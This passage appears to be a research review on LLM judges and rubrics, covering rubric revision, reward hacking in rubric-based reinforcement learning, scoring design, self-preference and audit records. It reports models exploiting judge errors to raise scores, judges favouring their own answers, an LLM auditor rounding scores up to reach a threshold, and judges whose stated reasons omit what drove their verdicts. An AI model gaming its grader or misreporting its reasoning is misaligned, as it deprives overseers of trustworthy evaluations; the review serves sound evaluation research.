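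### Revisions that change the standard

Teams also revise rubrics that already work, and an easy way to do this is to ask a language model to look for ambiguities and gaps. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. Its main test used security reports on 12 invented cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. For each system, one researcher wrote six yes/no checks, and a report passed only if the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered yes to all six. Under this rubric, 97.2% of the correct reports passed.

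Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the checks over four rounds, with ordinary instructions to fix ambiguities, gaps and anything another judge might misread. By the end, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed, and 11.1% passed in a repeat of the experiment. The pass rate was also 5.6% after four rounds of review by Claude Haiku 5.5, but 63.9% after review by Sonnet.

For example, one of the invented systems had a publicly readable folder of payroll files, and logging was off on the account that held them. The original checks required a report to mention both problems. After four rounds, a report also had to recommend a fix, mention that logging was off on a second account, and note at least one minor weakness, such as a missing lock. The three correct reports did none of this, so they all failed. Opus's notes make each change look like a reasonable clarification, so someone reading only the notes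 could easily have approved them all.

The usual tests can miss that a rubric rejects too many correct reports. Developers often build a test set by planting defects, so most of its items are flawed. A rubric that passes 5.6% of correct reports and catches 98.6% of flawed ones is 89% accurate when nine in ten reports are flawed, but only 52% accurate when half are. Requiring a report to pass every check increases the number of correct reports rejected. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten (0.95¹⁰).

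Review made another rubric too lenient. The researchers had improved it using 36 reports labelled pass or fail, and the improved version had a new open check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Opus deleted this check for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". Only this check guarded against omissions that the rubric's author had not foreseen. Without it, the share of these omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and to 8.3% in another.

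The same happened with RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people had labelled answers as faithful to their sources or not. After two rounds of review, the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 71.4% to 48.2%.

Asgari and colleagues measured each check's contribution by dividing every failed report equally among the checks that failed it, so if k checks failed a report, each got a share of 1/k. This share is the check's Shapley value, a standard way in game theory of dividing a joint result. If the checks are added to the rubric in random order, the first of the k to be added turns the report from a pass to a fail, and each of the k is equally likely to be first.

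A check gets credit for its share in failing flawed reports and blame for its share in failing correct ones. If only one check fails a flawed report, that check has a "unique catch", and deleting it would let the report through. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 carried any blame, so most of the deleted checks were doing no harm.

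The researchers then tested four gates, which are rules that decide whether to accept a revision:

| Gate | Rule | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (R) | Reject a revision that makes verdicts on labelled examples noticeably worse | Accepted one that changed no verdict on those examples but cut correct reports passed elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Provenance (P) | Freeze checks that came from people or labels; block new checks that fail more than half of all reports | Admitted harmful checks that failed a minority of reports |
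| Shapley (S) | Block deletions that lose a unique catch, additions with any blame, and rewrites that do either kind of harm | Allowed deletion of checks for flaws that were rare in the labelled examples |
| Combined (S+P) | Apply both the Shapley and provenance rules | Missed a rewritten check because its text no longer resembled the original |

The combined gate kept 9 of 10 series within five points of where they started. It needs labelled outputs, and these experiments used 36 to 48 per dataset. On the two datasets with human labels, the gated versions of the label-improved rubrics caught fewer flawed outputs than the ungated versions, by up to 4.1 percentage points, but passed more of the correct ones.

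The gate preserves a rubric's blind spots as well as its strengths. Neither the original hand-written rubric nor its gated revision caught any of the unforeseen omissions. The ungated revision caught 91.7% of them, but it was useless because it failed almost everything else too. The samples were small and all the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But a fall from 97% to 6% is far too large to be noise.

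Outside evidence improved a bad rubric. A model-written draft for the security reports passed only 5.6% of the correct ones, and revising it once using the 36 labelled reports raised that to more than 80%. When the model wrote its own test cases instead, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72, but the rubric was no better because the tests used the model's own standard for a good report.

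*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific writing. The initial model-written rubrics scored a model's text higher than expert writing, and repeated revision against human examples reversed this by the fourth iteration. However, the revised rubrics rewarded writers for turning each section into a "mini-paper".

### Training a model on the rubric that grades it

In reinforcement learning with a rubric, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rubric can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the answers adapt to it.

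Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways this can happen. In one, the judge makes mistakes and the model learns to benefit from them. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the same answers with the same rubrics.

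With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the whole panel at first rejected 39% of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met, and that share rose to 65% during training. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge helps a lot with at least this problem.

A judge can also apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves something out. On medical questions, after training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

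A plausible reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. But this is only a correlation, and the judges that worked without a rubric have biases too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the finding with criteria written by physicians and kept out of training. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the held-out physician criteria, which concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. A language model, rather than clinicians, applied both sets of criteria.

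Answers had become four times as long, but length was apparently not the main cause of the drop in score, since cutting them by 42% did not restore it. In writing and dialogue, however, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

The researchers attribute the loss to weighted sums, which let a model miss the one thing that matters and make up the points on minor items. Grouping the same criteria and requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also lists failures that void a whole group, raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. With grouping, one misguided criterion can fail a good answer, which is the risk Asgari and colleagues found. Changing how a rubric combines its criteria changes the standard, even if the wording of every criterion stays the same.

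Developers can at least watch for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading new kinds of prompts every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the judges' scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. The comparison may not reveal an omission in the rubric, because both judges use the same criteria.

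*RubricOpt* (2026) has the model in training propose edits to its own rubric. A fixed program accepts an edit only if the edit cites evidence, stays tied to one of eight set factors and is small enough. The evidence includes results on outside tasks, which is better than self-review alone. The program checks the form of an edit and where it came from, but an edit can pass these checks and still lower the standard.

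## How a judge scores each criterion, and whether its scores follow the rubric

Two teams using the same frozen rubric and the same judge can still get different scores. One team might send the judge all the criteria at once while the other sends them one at a time, or one might let the judge choose the total while the other computes it from the criterion scores. Autorubric, a framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, is a convenient guide to these choices because it makes most of them configurable settings.

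### From criteria to verdicts

Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, mainly to limit the halo effect, and the judge returns a verdict with a reason of one or two sentences. Separate calls cost more. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so a panel of three judges would need about 30 calls to grade one reply. The calls can run at the same time, and caching the text they share makes them cheaper.

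Developers also have to choose between yes/no criteria, which suit requirements with a defensible threshold, and criteria with levels, which suit qualities that come in degrees. In the chatbot test described earlier, which used the synthetic dataset CHARM-100, Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash grade one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. The model matched the reference label 87% of the time, much more often than on the four criteria with levels. This isn't strong evidence for yes/no criteria in general, because the test included only one and a judge with fewer options will match more often by chance.

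A judge can also be accurate overall but miss most errors of one kind. Gemini classified replies as too short, about right or too long with 81% accuracy, but it caught 70% of the replies that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy could easily use this judge to train a chatbot and end up with one whose replies are too long.

The rating scale and the wording of the prompt affect how strict a judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. The models also marked 600 answers as right or wrong. Design choices rarely changed their accuracy on this task, but detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching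 models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy can stay the same because a stricter judge passes fewer wrong answers but fails more right ones.

### Adding up the verdicts

Once the judge has given its verdicts, ordinary code can combine them. Autorubric's calculation, used earlier in the chest-pain example, can be written as:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If a criterion has levels, v can also be between 0 and 1. If the result is negative, the score is 0.

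Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a penalty of 4. An answer meets the first and third criteria, misses the second and triggers the penalty:

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 − 4 × 1) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10

Without the penalty, the score would be 7/10. A wrong verdict on the penalty changes the score by 0.4, while a wrong verdict on the 2-point criterion changes it by 0.2, so it makes sense to check a judge most carefully on the heavily weighted items. (The accuracy section covers the effect of penalties in legal grading.) The floor at zero also hides some differences between answers. An answer that meets only the 2-point criterion and triggers the penalty has −2 points and scores 0, the same as an answer that meets no criteria and triggers no penalty.

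Autorubric lets the judge answer "cannot assess" when it can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion, so it isn't forced to guess between "met" and "unmet". The developer decides in advance whether to drop such a criterion, give it zero, give it partial credit or count it as a failure. If the judge can't assess the 3-point criterion in the example, giving it zero leaves the score at 3/10, while dropping it removes 3 points from the denominator and raises the score to 3/7, or 0.43. Dropping criteria can therefore favour answers that are hard to check, and a team that does this should report how often it dropped criteria for each model.

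With several judges, the developer also needs a voting rule, which can change the standard as much as a change in wording can. Autorubric offers majority, weighted, unanimous and "any" votes. Suppose three judges each recognise a met criterion 90% of the time and make their errors independently. The criterion then passes 97% of the time under majority voting, 73% if the vote must be unanimous, and 99.9% if one vote is enough. For penalties, the one-vote rule is the harshest, because a single mistaken judge can trigger the penalty.

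Judges' errors are correlated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them, after an adjustment for how each judge used the scale. A second judge from the same family therefore adds less independent evidence than the size of the panel suggests.

Mixing model families doesn't always help either. On CHARM-100, a panel from three families matched 57.1% of the labels, while Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4%. The other two members, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B, matched only 51.0% and 19.4%, so they could outvote the best judge when it was right. Running Gemini several times and combining its votes raised agreement by at most 1.1 points. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences may be noise, but the choice of judge clearly mattered more than the other settings.

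### What brings a judge closer to human graders

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these choices against human scores, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old, as judges. Some of the material was school essays on three topics, with overall scores from one group of raters and scores for traits such as organisation and word choice from another. The rest was 50 instructions, each with outputs from five models. Three experts had given each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction.

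The judges gave overall scores and scored each criterion in three ways: with all the criteria in one call, with a separate call for each, and with separate calls plus three scored examples and any further available context. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how often the judge and the humans rank a pair of texts in the same order with how often they rank it in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. In this table, the essay figures for separate criteria are averages over four or five traits.

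| Judge and material | One overall score | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, argumentative essays | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, essays about a text (first topic) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, essays about a text (second topic) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
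| Llama, argumentative essays | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama, essays about a text (first topic) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama, essays about a text (second topic) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama, instruction following | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Separate calls helped most with instruction following, where they nearly tripled the agreement. With all the questions in one call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". For essays, the benefit was smaller and depended on the judge. Separate calls brought Llama significantly closer to the human scores on 11 of the 13 traits. They did the same for GPT-4o on only 6, and a single call was significantly better on 4 others.

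Examples and context had an even more uneven effect. Compared with plain separate calls, they significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay traits, by 0.01 to 0.11. For Llama, they helped significantly on 2 traits and hurt on 3, all in the argumentative essays. Because Huynh and colleagues added examples and context together, it isn't clear which was responsible. Neither judge gained significantly over separate calls on instruction following, possibly because the examples there came from other instructions with different yes/no questions.

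Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the effect of examples varied by judge. On chemistry exam answers, five graded examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse. On CHARM-100, removing the examples lowered GPT-5.4-nano's performance by 2.7 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.1. Examples that helped one judge may therefore not help its replacement.

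The table also shows that the single overall score had the highest agreement in seven of the eight rows, so more detailed grading shouldn't be assumed to be more accurate. The comparison isn't quite fair for essays, because the overall and trait scores came from different rubrics and raters, and traits may be harder to agree on. But for instruction following, the same experts gave both kinds of rating, and the judges still agreed with them more on the overall score.

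### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

Many judges score several criteria and then choose an overall verdict in the same response. Nothing forces the verdict to match the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed a measure of how well it does, which they call schematic adherence. They had judges compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. A regression finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict, o, from the five criterion scores, f₁ to f₅:

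o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

The β values are the weights, and ε is the part of the verdict that the criterion scores don't explain. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, so that, for example, poor style can count for less when an answer is also wrong. Schematic adherence is the R² of the better-fitting version, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that it explains. It ranges from 0, when the scores don't help predict the verdicts, to 1, when the verdicts follow exactly from the scores.

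These are the results on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users:

| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.10–0.13 |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites the range from 0.10 to 0.74 from the 2025 study without measuring it again. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer judges. All four models are far behind current ones, so the study's method is now more useful than its numbers.

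A low R² isn't necessarily a fault, because the prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and more to style in poetry would get a lower R² from a regression with one fixed set of weights. But this seems unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's own criterion scores left 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained.

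A high R² can also be misleading, because a judge can have high schematic adherence without really applying the criteria. If it picks an answer first and then fills in five scores to match, R² will be close to 1. There were signs of this in the 2025 study, where most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

If code computes the total from the verdicts with fixed weights, there is no gap between the two. When human graders add up points, their totals also follow the criteria closely. In Rao and Callison-Burch's regression on the teaching assistants' scores for the chemistry answers, the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation for three of the four questions.

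But a correctly added total can still include wrong verdicts. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), two judges applied the same five-item yes/no checklist to 1,400 simulated patent examinations, and the total was the number of items passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave full marks to 81.0% of the examinations and GPT-5.6 Sol to 27.2%. At least one judge must often have been wrong about individual items, and the totals don't show which one. Fitting scores to the human scale, discussed later, can correct a judge that is too lenient on average, but it can't recover the right verdict on each item.

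### When the numbers influence the score

The numbers on a scale from 1 to 5 are supposed to be only labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They left the criteria unchanged and converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same result with either scale.

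Judges also change some scores when nothing about the prompt has changed. To allow for this, the researchers ran the normal version twice and calculated a deficit:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when rerun, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's agreement dropped only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. The two judges would have looked equally robust without the repeated normal run as a baseline.

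Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30. In 25 of those 30, the confidence interval was entirely above zero. The largest deficit was 33.3 points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale, which allows more ways to disagree. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the deficit, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks.

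Ordinary scores aren't necessarily wrong by the same amount, since nearly all rubrics give better answers higher numbers. People would probably make mistakes with a reversed scale too. But the test does show that the number itself influences the score, sometimes enough to change a ranking. On the BiGGen-Bench benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the same systems under the two scales had a correlation of only 0.286.

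Judges tended to be steadier when they could check an answer against a text. On the news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring consistency with the source article and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Safety on BiGGen-Bench was an exception, since it was among the most affected criteria there even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

Averaging the normal and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but by at most 0.04, and some of that gain may come from having a second score. An alternative that takes less computation might be to have the judge choose a described level and code assign the number, as Autorubric allows. The experiment covered only numbered scales, so it is unclear whether this would help, or whether yes/no verdicts have a similar problem.

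### One impression behind several criteria

Even when a judge scores every criterion separately, all the scores may reflect one general impression. In the essay study, Huynh and colleagues compared each judge's overall ranking of the essays with the ranking implied by its trait scores. When GPT-4o scored all the traits in one call, its two rankings had a tau of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the humans. Its rankings agreed this closely even though the two rubrics measured somewhat different things. For example, spelling and punctuation counted as a trait, but raters were supposed to ignore them in the overall score. However, the humans' overall and trait scores came from different people, which tends to lower their tau, so the gap is weak evidence on its own that GPT-4o scored from a general impression.

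In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined whether models represent a rubric's criteria separately. They recorded activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text, in 25 open-weight models of up to 10.3 billion parameters. The models were grading 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese college students, whose rubric has six criteria.

The researchers took 26 good responses and had a larger model write altered versions, each worse on a single criterion, for instance by adding only grammar mistakes. Two trained raters identified the intended criterion in all 104 altered versions. For each criterion, the researchers then subtracted the average activations for the altered versions from those for the originals. The resulting "direction" roughly captures how the activations differ when, say, the grammar is better. In the two longer writing tasks,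 different criteria had partly distinct directions, so the models represented them separately to some extent.

The researchers then added these directions to the activations while a model graded an altered response, and measured the change in its overall score. If the model used the criteria separately, the grammar direction should have raised the score of a response with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction did. But on average, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, about 2% of its effect. For the four criteria that affected the score and that the researchers could measure reliably, none of the 10 possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction. The results were similar for the seven models that agreed best with human graders.

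These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and much smaller than the models people normally use as judges. The experiment also measured the overall score, so it doesn't show that a judge would fail when asked about grammar alone. Human graders have halo effects too, and the models may have reproduced a pattern in human ratings. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a judge's criterion scores as independent measurements without testing them. One fairly simple test is to damage only the grammar of some good answers and see whether the other scores fall too.

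### Judges grading their own answers

Pombal and colleagues measured how much self-preference remains when a judge uses a rubric. For criteria that an answer fails, they took the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers and divided it by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If those rates are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

With simple formatting and wording instructions, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The evidence is stronger for programming problems, where the criteria were tests that the code had to pass and the judge had to predict each result. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio probably reflects a small number of errors, mostly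 in judging its own code.

A model acting as judge is most likely to miss its own mistakes, but the cause may not be favouritism. Better models may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would be more likely to miss. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing problems of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, though it fell to 0 in the easiest. A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may also misunderstand it while grading, and the check for difficulty doesn't rule that out.

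On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points more out of 100 than its general leniency would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. Self-preference was measured against the majority verdict of five language models, including some from the same families as the judges, so the true bias may be larger. It was stronger on penalties than on positive criteria, and stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for many other topics.

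Scoring each criterion in a separate call helps against halo effects, but it made self-preference slightly worse than scoring all the criteria at once. A panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the mix of families. Leaving out criteria that judges disagreed on also helped, but this could easily remove difficult criteria that a good evaluation needs.

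Newer evidence on self-preference is more reassuring. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges running on the model 5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. Both sets of judges rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and the gap was smaller with the Sonnet judges. A comparison of only two models can't separate self-preference from other differences between them, so a judge unrelated to the models being compared is still the safer choice.

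## Fixing the rubric and recording the evidence for each score

To reconstruct a judge's score, an auditor needs the exact version of the rubric, the judge model and its settings, the full prompt, the response and the judge's raw output. The auditor also needs the verdict on each criterion, the passages the judge cited for it, and the code that combined the verdicts. Chen and colleagues add a harder requirement, that outsiders should be able to verify a score without relying on the judge's own reasoning.

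### An example of an audit record

Suppose a chatbot gives this reply to someone with chest pain: "Chest pain can be serious. Call 911 now and ask how long the ambulance will take. If it's more than ten minutes, drive yourself to the hospital." A judge grades it with the chest-pain rubric from earlier. An invented record of the score might contain:

| Part of the record | What the team stores |
|---|---|
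| Rubric | Chest-pain rubric, version 1.2, with its hash |
| Judge | Exact model version, provider, date, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Prompt | Everything sent to the judge, word for word |
| Response | The chatbot's full reply |
| Raw output | The judge's text before software extracted the verdicts |
| Aggregation | Scoring script, version 3: (5 + 2 + 1 − 4) / 8 = 0.50 |
| Human review | None yet |

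The verdicts would be:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Cited passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling emergency services | 5 | Met | "Call 911 now" |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 2 | Met | "ask how long the ambulance will take" |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Met | Whole reply |
| Suggests driving to hospital alone | −4 | Met | "drive yourself to the hospital" |

The score is wrong, even though every quoted passage is in the reply and the sum is right. The reply contains no question about how long the pain has lasted, so it should have received 2 points out of 8, or 0.25. Anyone who reads the record can spot this mistake quickly, but a program that checked only the quotations and the arithmetic would have missed it.

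The hash is a short string that a program computes from the rubric file, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. If the team published the hash before scoring began, an auditor can recompute it and confirm that nobody has edited the rubric since. If the team kept the hash only on its own servers, the check is much weaker, because someone could have replaced the rubric and the hash together. The hash also doesn't prove that the judge received this rubric, which is one reason to keep the full prompt.

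*OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading system that keeps most of these things. UT Southwestern Medical Center has used it since 2023, mainly for clinical skills exams. Each run stores the rubric, the prompts, the model's name, the raw output, links from each criterion to its evidence, instructions for repeating the run, and whether a person accepted or overrode each score. An input hash covers the rubric, the graded file and the name of the criterion, so it stays the same when a different model grades the same work. An output hash also covers the model and its provider. Neither hash includes settings such as the temperature, so the record has to hold those separately.

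Even a complete record may not let an auditor reproduce the score. Shakur and colleagues point out that a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, and that a downloaded model can behave differently under different serving software. In the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and one model version became unavailable partway through.

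### Checking the quotations and the sum

Code can do some of the auditing. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a program checks that each quotation appears verbatim in the archived page. An LLM checks paraphrases the program can't match, and must support every finding with a quotation that the program then checks. Quotations that fail go to a human, and only humans can make an adverse finding that requires judgment. The researchers let the LLM do a type of check only after it had agreed with human labels in at least 90% of test cases. Even so, a further 41 cases showed that it rejected faithful citations for one type of fact.

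Another useful check is whether the score follows from the findings. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) had an LLM audit research projects containing planted faults. For one type of fault, the model flagged the problem as critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of 23 projects, it rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper suggests having code compute the verdict from the model's findings, much as Autorubric does, so that anyone with the findings could repeat the calculation.

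A real quotation may still not support the claim it accompanies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and attach a quotation from medical guidelines to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partly supported most of the rest. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so the claims were mostly supportable but the model had chosen the quotations poorly.

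These were answers to questions rather than a judge's verdicts, and an LLM decided whether each quotation was sufficient. But a judge that must cite a passage for every criterion has much the same task, so the proportion of quotations that pass a text-matching check is a poor measure of how well a judge supports its verdicts.

### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

The written reasons in a record can leave out something that changed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older judges choose between two answers with made-up labels, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. When GPT-4o judged answers to factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often it chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its written reasons. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing,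 the change was 71 points, and its reasons also left out the dates. A recent date can be a good reason to prefer a factual answer, but the judge should then have included it in its reasons.

A judge can also mention something that made little difference. Qwen3 235B referred to the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model can repeat a hint and still reason independently of it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Counting mentions is therefore a rough test of faithfulness. Still, an auditor who read only GPT-4o's reasons could not have discovered the effect of the dates.

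The criterion may influence a judge's verdict less than a reader of the record would think. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the replies unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but only 16.8% of verdicts reversed in the tests with Gemma and 32.2% in those with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some were probably faulty, but it is unlikely that most were.

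Asking another model whether the reasons are right may not help much. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated whether explanations of why a system had denied a request gave the correct reasons. They gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). To find out what influences a judge, an auditor usually has to change something and run the judge again, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with the labels.

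### How RULERS scores a text

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage framework for scoring with an off-the-shelf judge. The scoring process includes a locked rubric and checked quotations.

In the first stage, a language model turns the human rubric into a "bundle" of traits, 20 checklist items and rules about evidence. The framework hashes the bundle and uses it unchanged for every text. One of the test sets is ASAP 2.0, a collection of school essays that people scored from 1 to 6. Its official rubric gives a single overall score, which the bundle divides into four traits: claim, evidence, organization and language.

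Locking fixes one interpretation of the rubric, whether or not it is a good one. Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times with GPT-4o and got noticeably different bundles. For SummHF, a set of summaries, the number of items requiring a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. For ASAP 2.0, one item in one of the three bundles had no basis in the official rubric. So someone should read the bundle before locking it. The earlier questions about who may revise a rubric also apply to the bundle.

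In the second stage, the judge reads the text, split into numbered sentences and paragraphs, and marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Code then computes a score for each trait:

trait score = round(1 + (S − 1) × μ)

S is the top of the scale, and μ is the average decision for the trait's items, divided by 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a trait on the six-point scale has five items, marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1.2, μ is 0.6, and the trait score is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. If the last item had been marked 1, the unrounded score would have been 4.5. Python's built-in rounding function turns 4.5 into 4, while the rule most people learn at school gives 5, so an auditor needs the code as well as the formula.

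The judge also has to supply evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the item. It quotes a sentence for a clear claim or a grammar mistake, cites part of a paragraph for the development of an argument, and writes a short diagnosis with supporting passages for overall flow. Some qualities can't be tied to any passage, so the judge marks those decisions as less certain or flags them for human review. Code checks that each quotation appears where the judge said it does. In one version of the paper, a trait with too few valid quotations can't receive a high score. The check only matches text, so it would have accepted the quotation about the ambulance in the chest-pain record.

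Hong and colleagues publish the trace for one ASAP essay, which urges readers to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. The judge gave the essay's language a 1 for grammar, spelling and mechanics, citing the misspelled "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The four trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score was 4, the same as the human score. But the count of sentence quotations is four in one part of the trace and two in another, the kind of discrepancy an audit record is useful for catching.

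The third stage adjusts the scores to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression combines the trait scores with a few other features, including the length of the essay and the judge's confidence. RULERS then matches the distribution of the results to that of the human scores, so that a text at the 30th percentile of the model's results gets the human score at the 30th percentile. (Calibration in general comes later.)

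### Where the improvement comes from

Comparing RULERS with plain direct scoring would give it credit for the calibration as well. Hong and colleagues therefore also calibrated the direct scores, using the same procedure and the same number of examples. For direct scoring, the judge read the original rubric and gave one overall score. These are the quadratic weighted kappas (QWK) with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

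| Material | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, school essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
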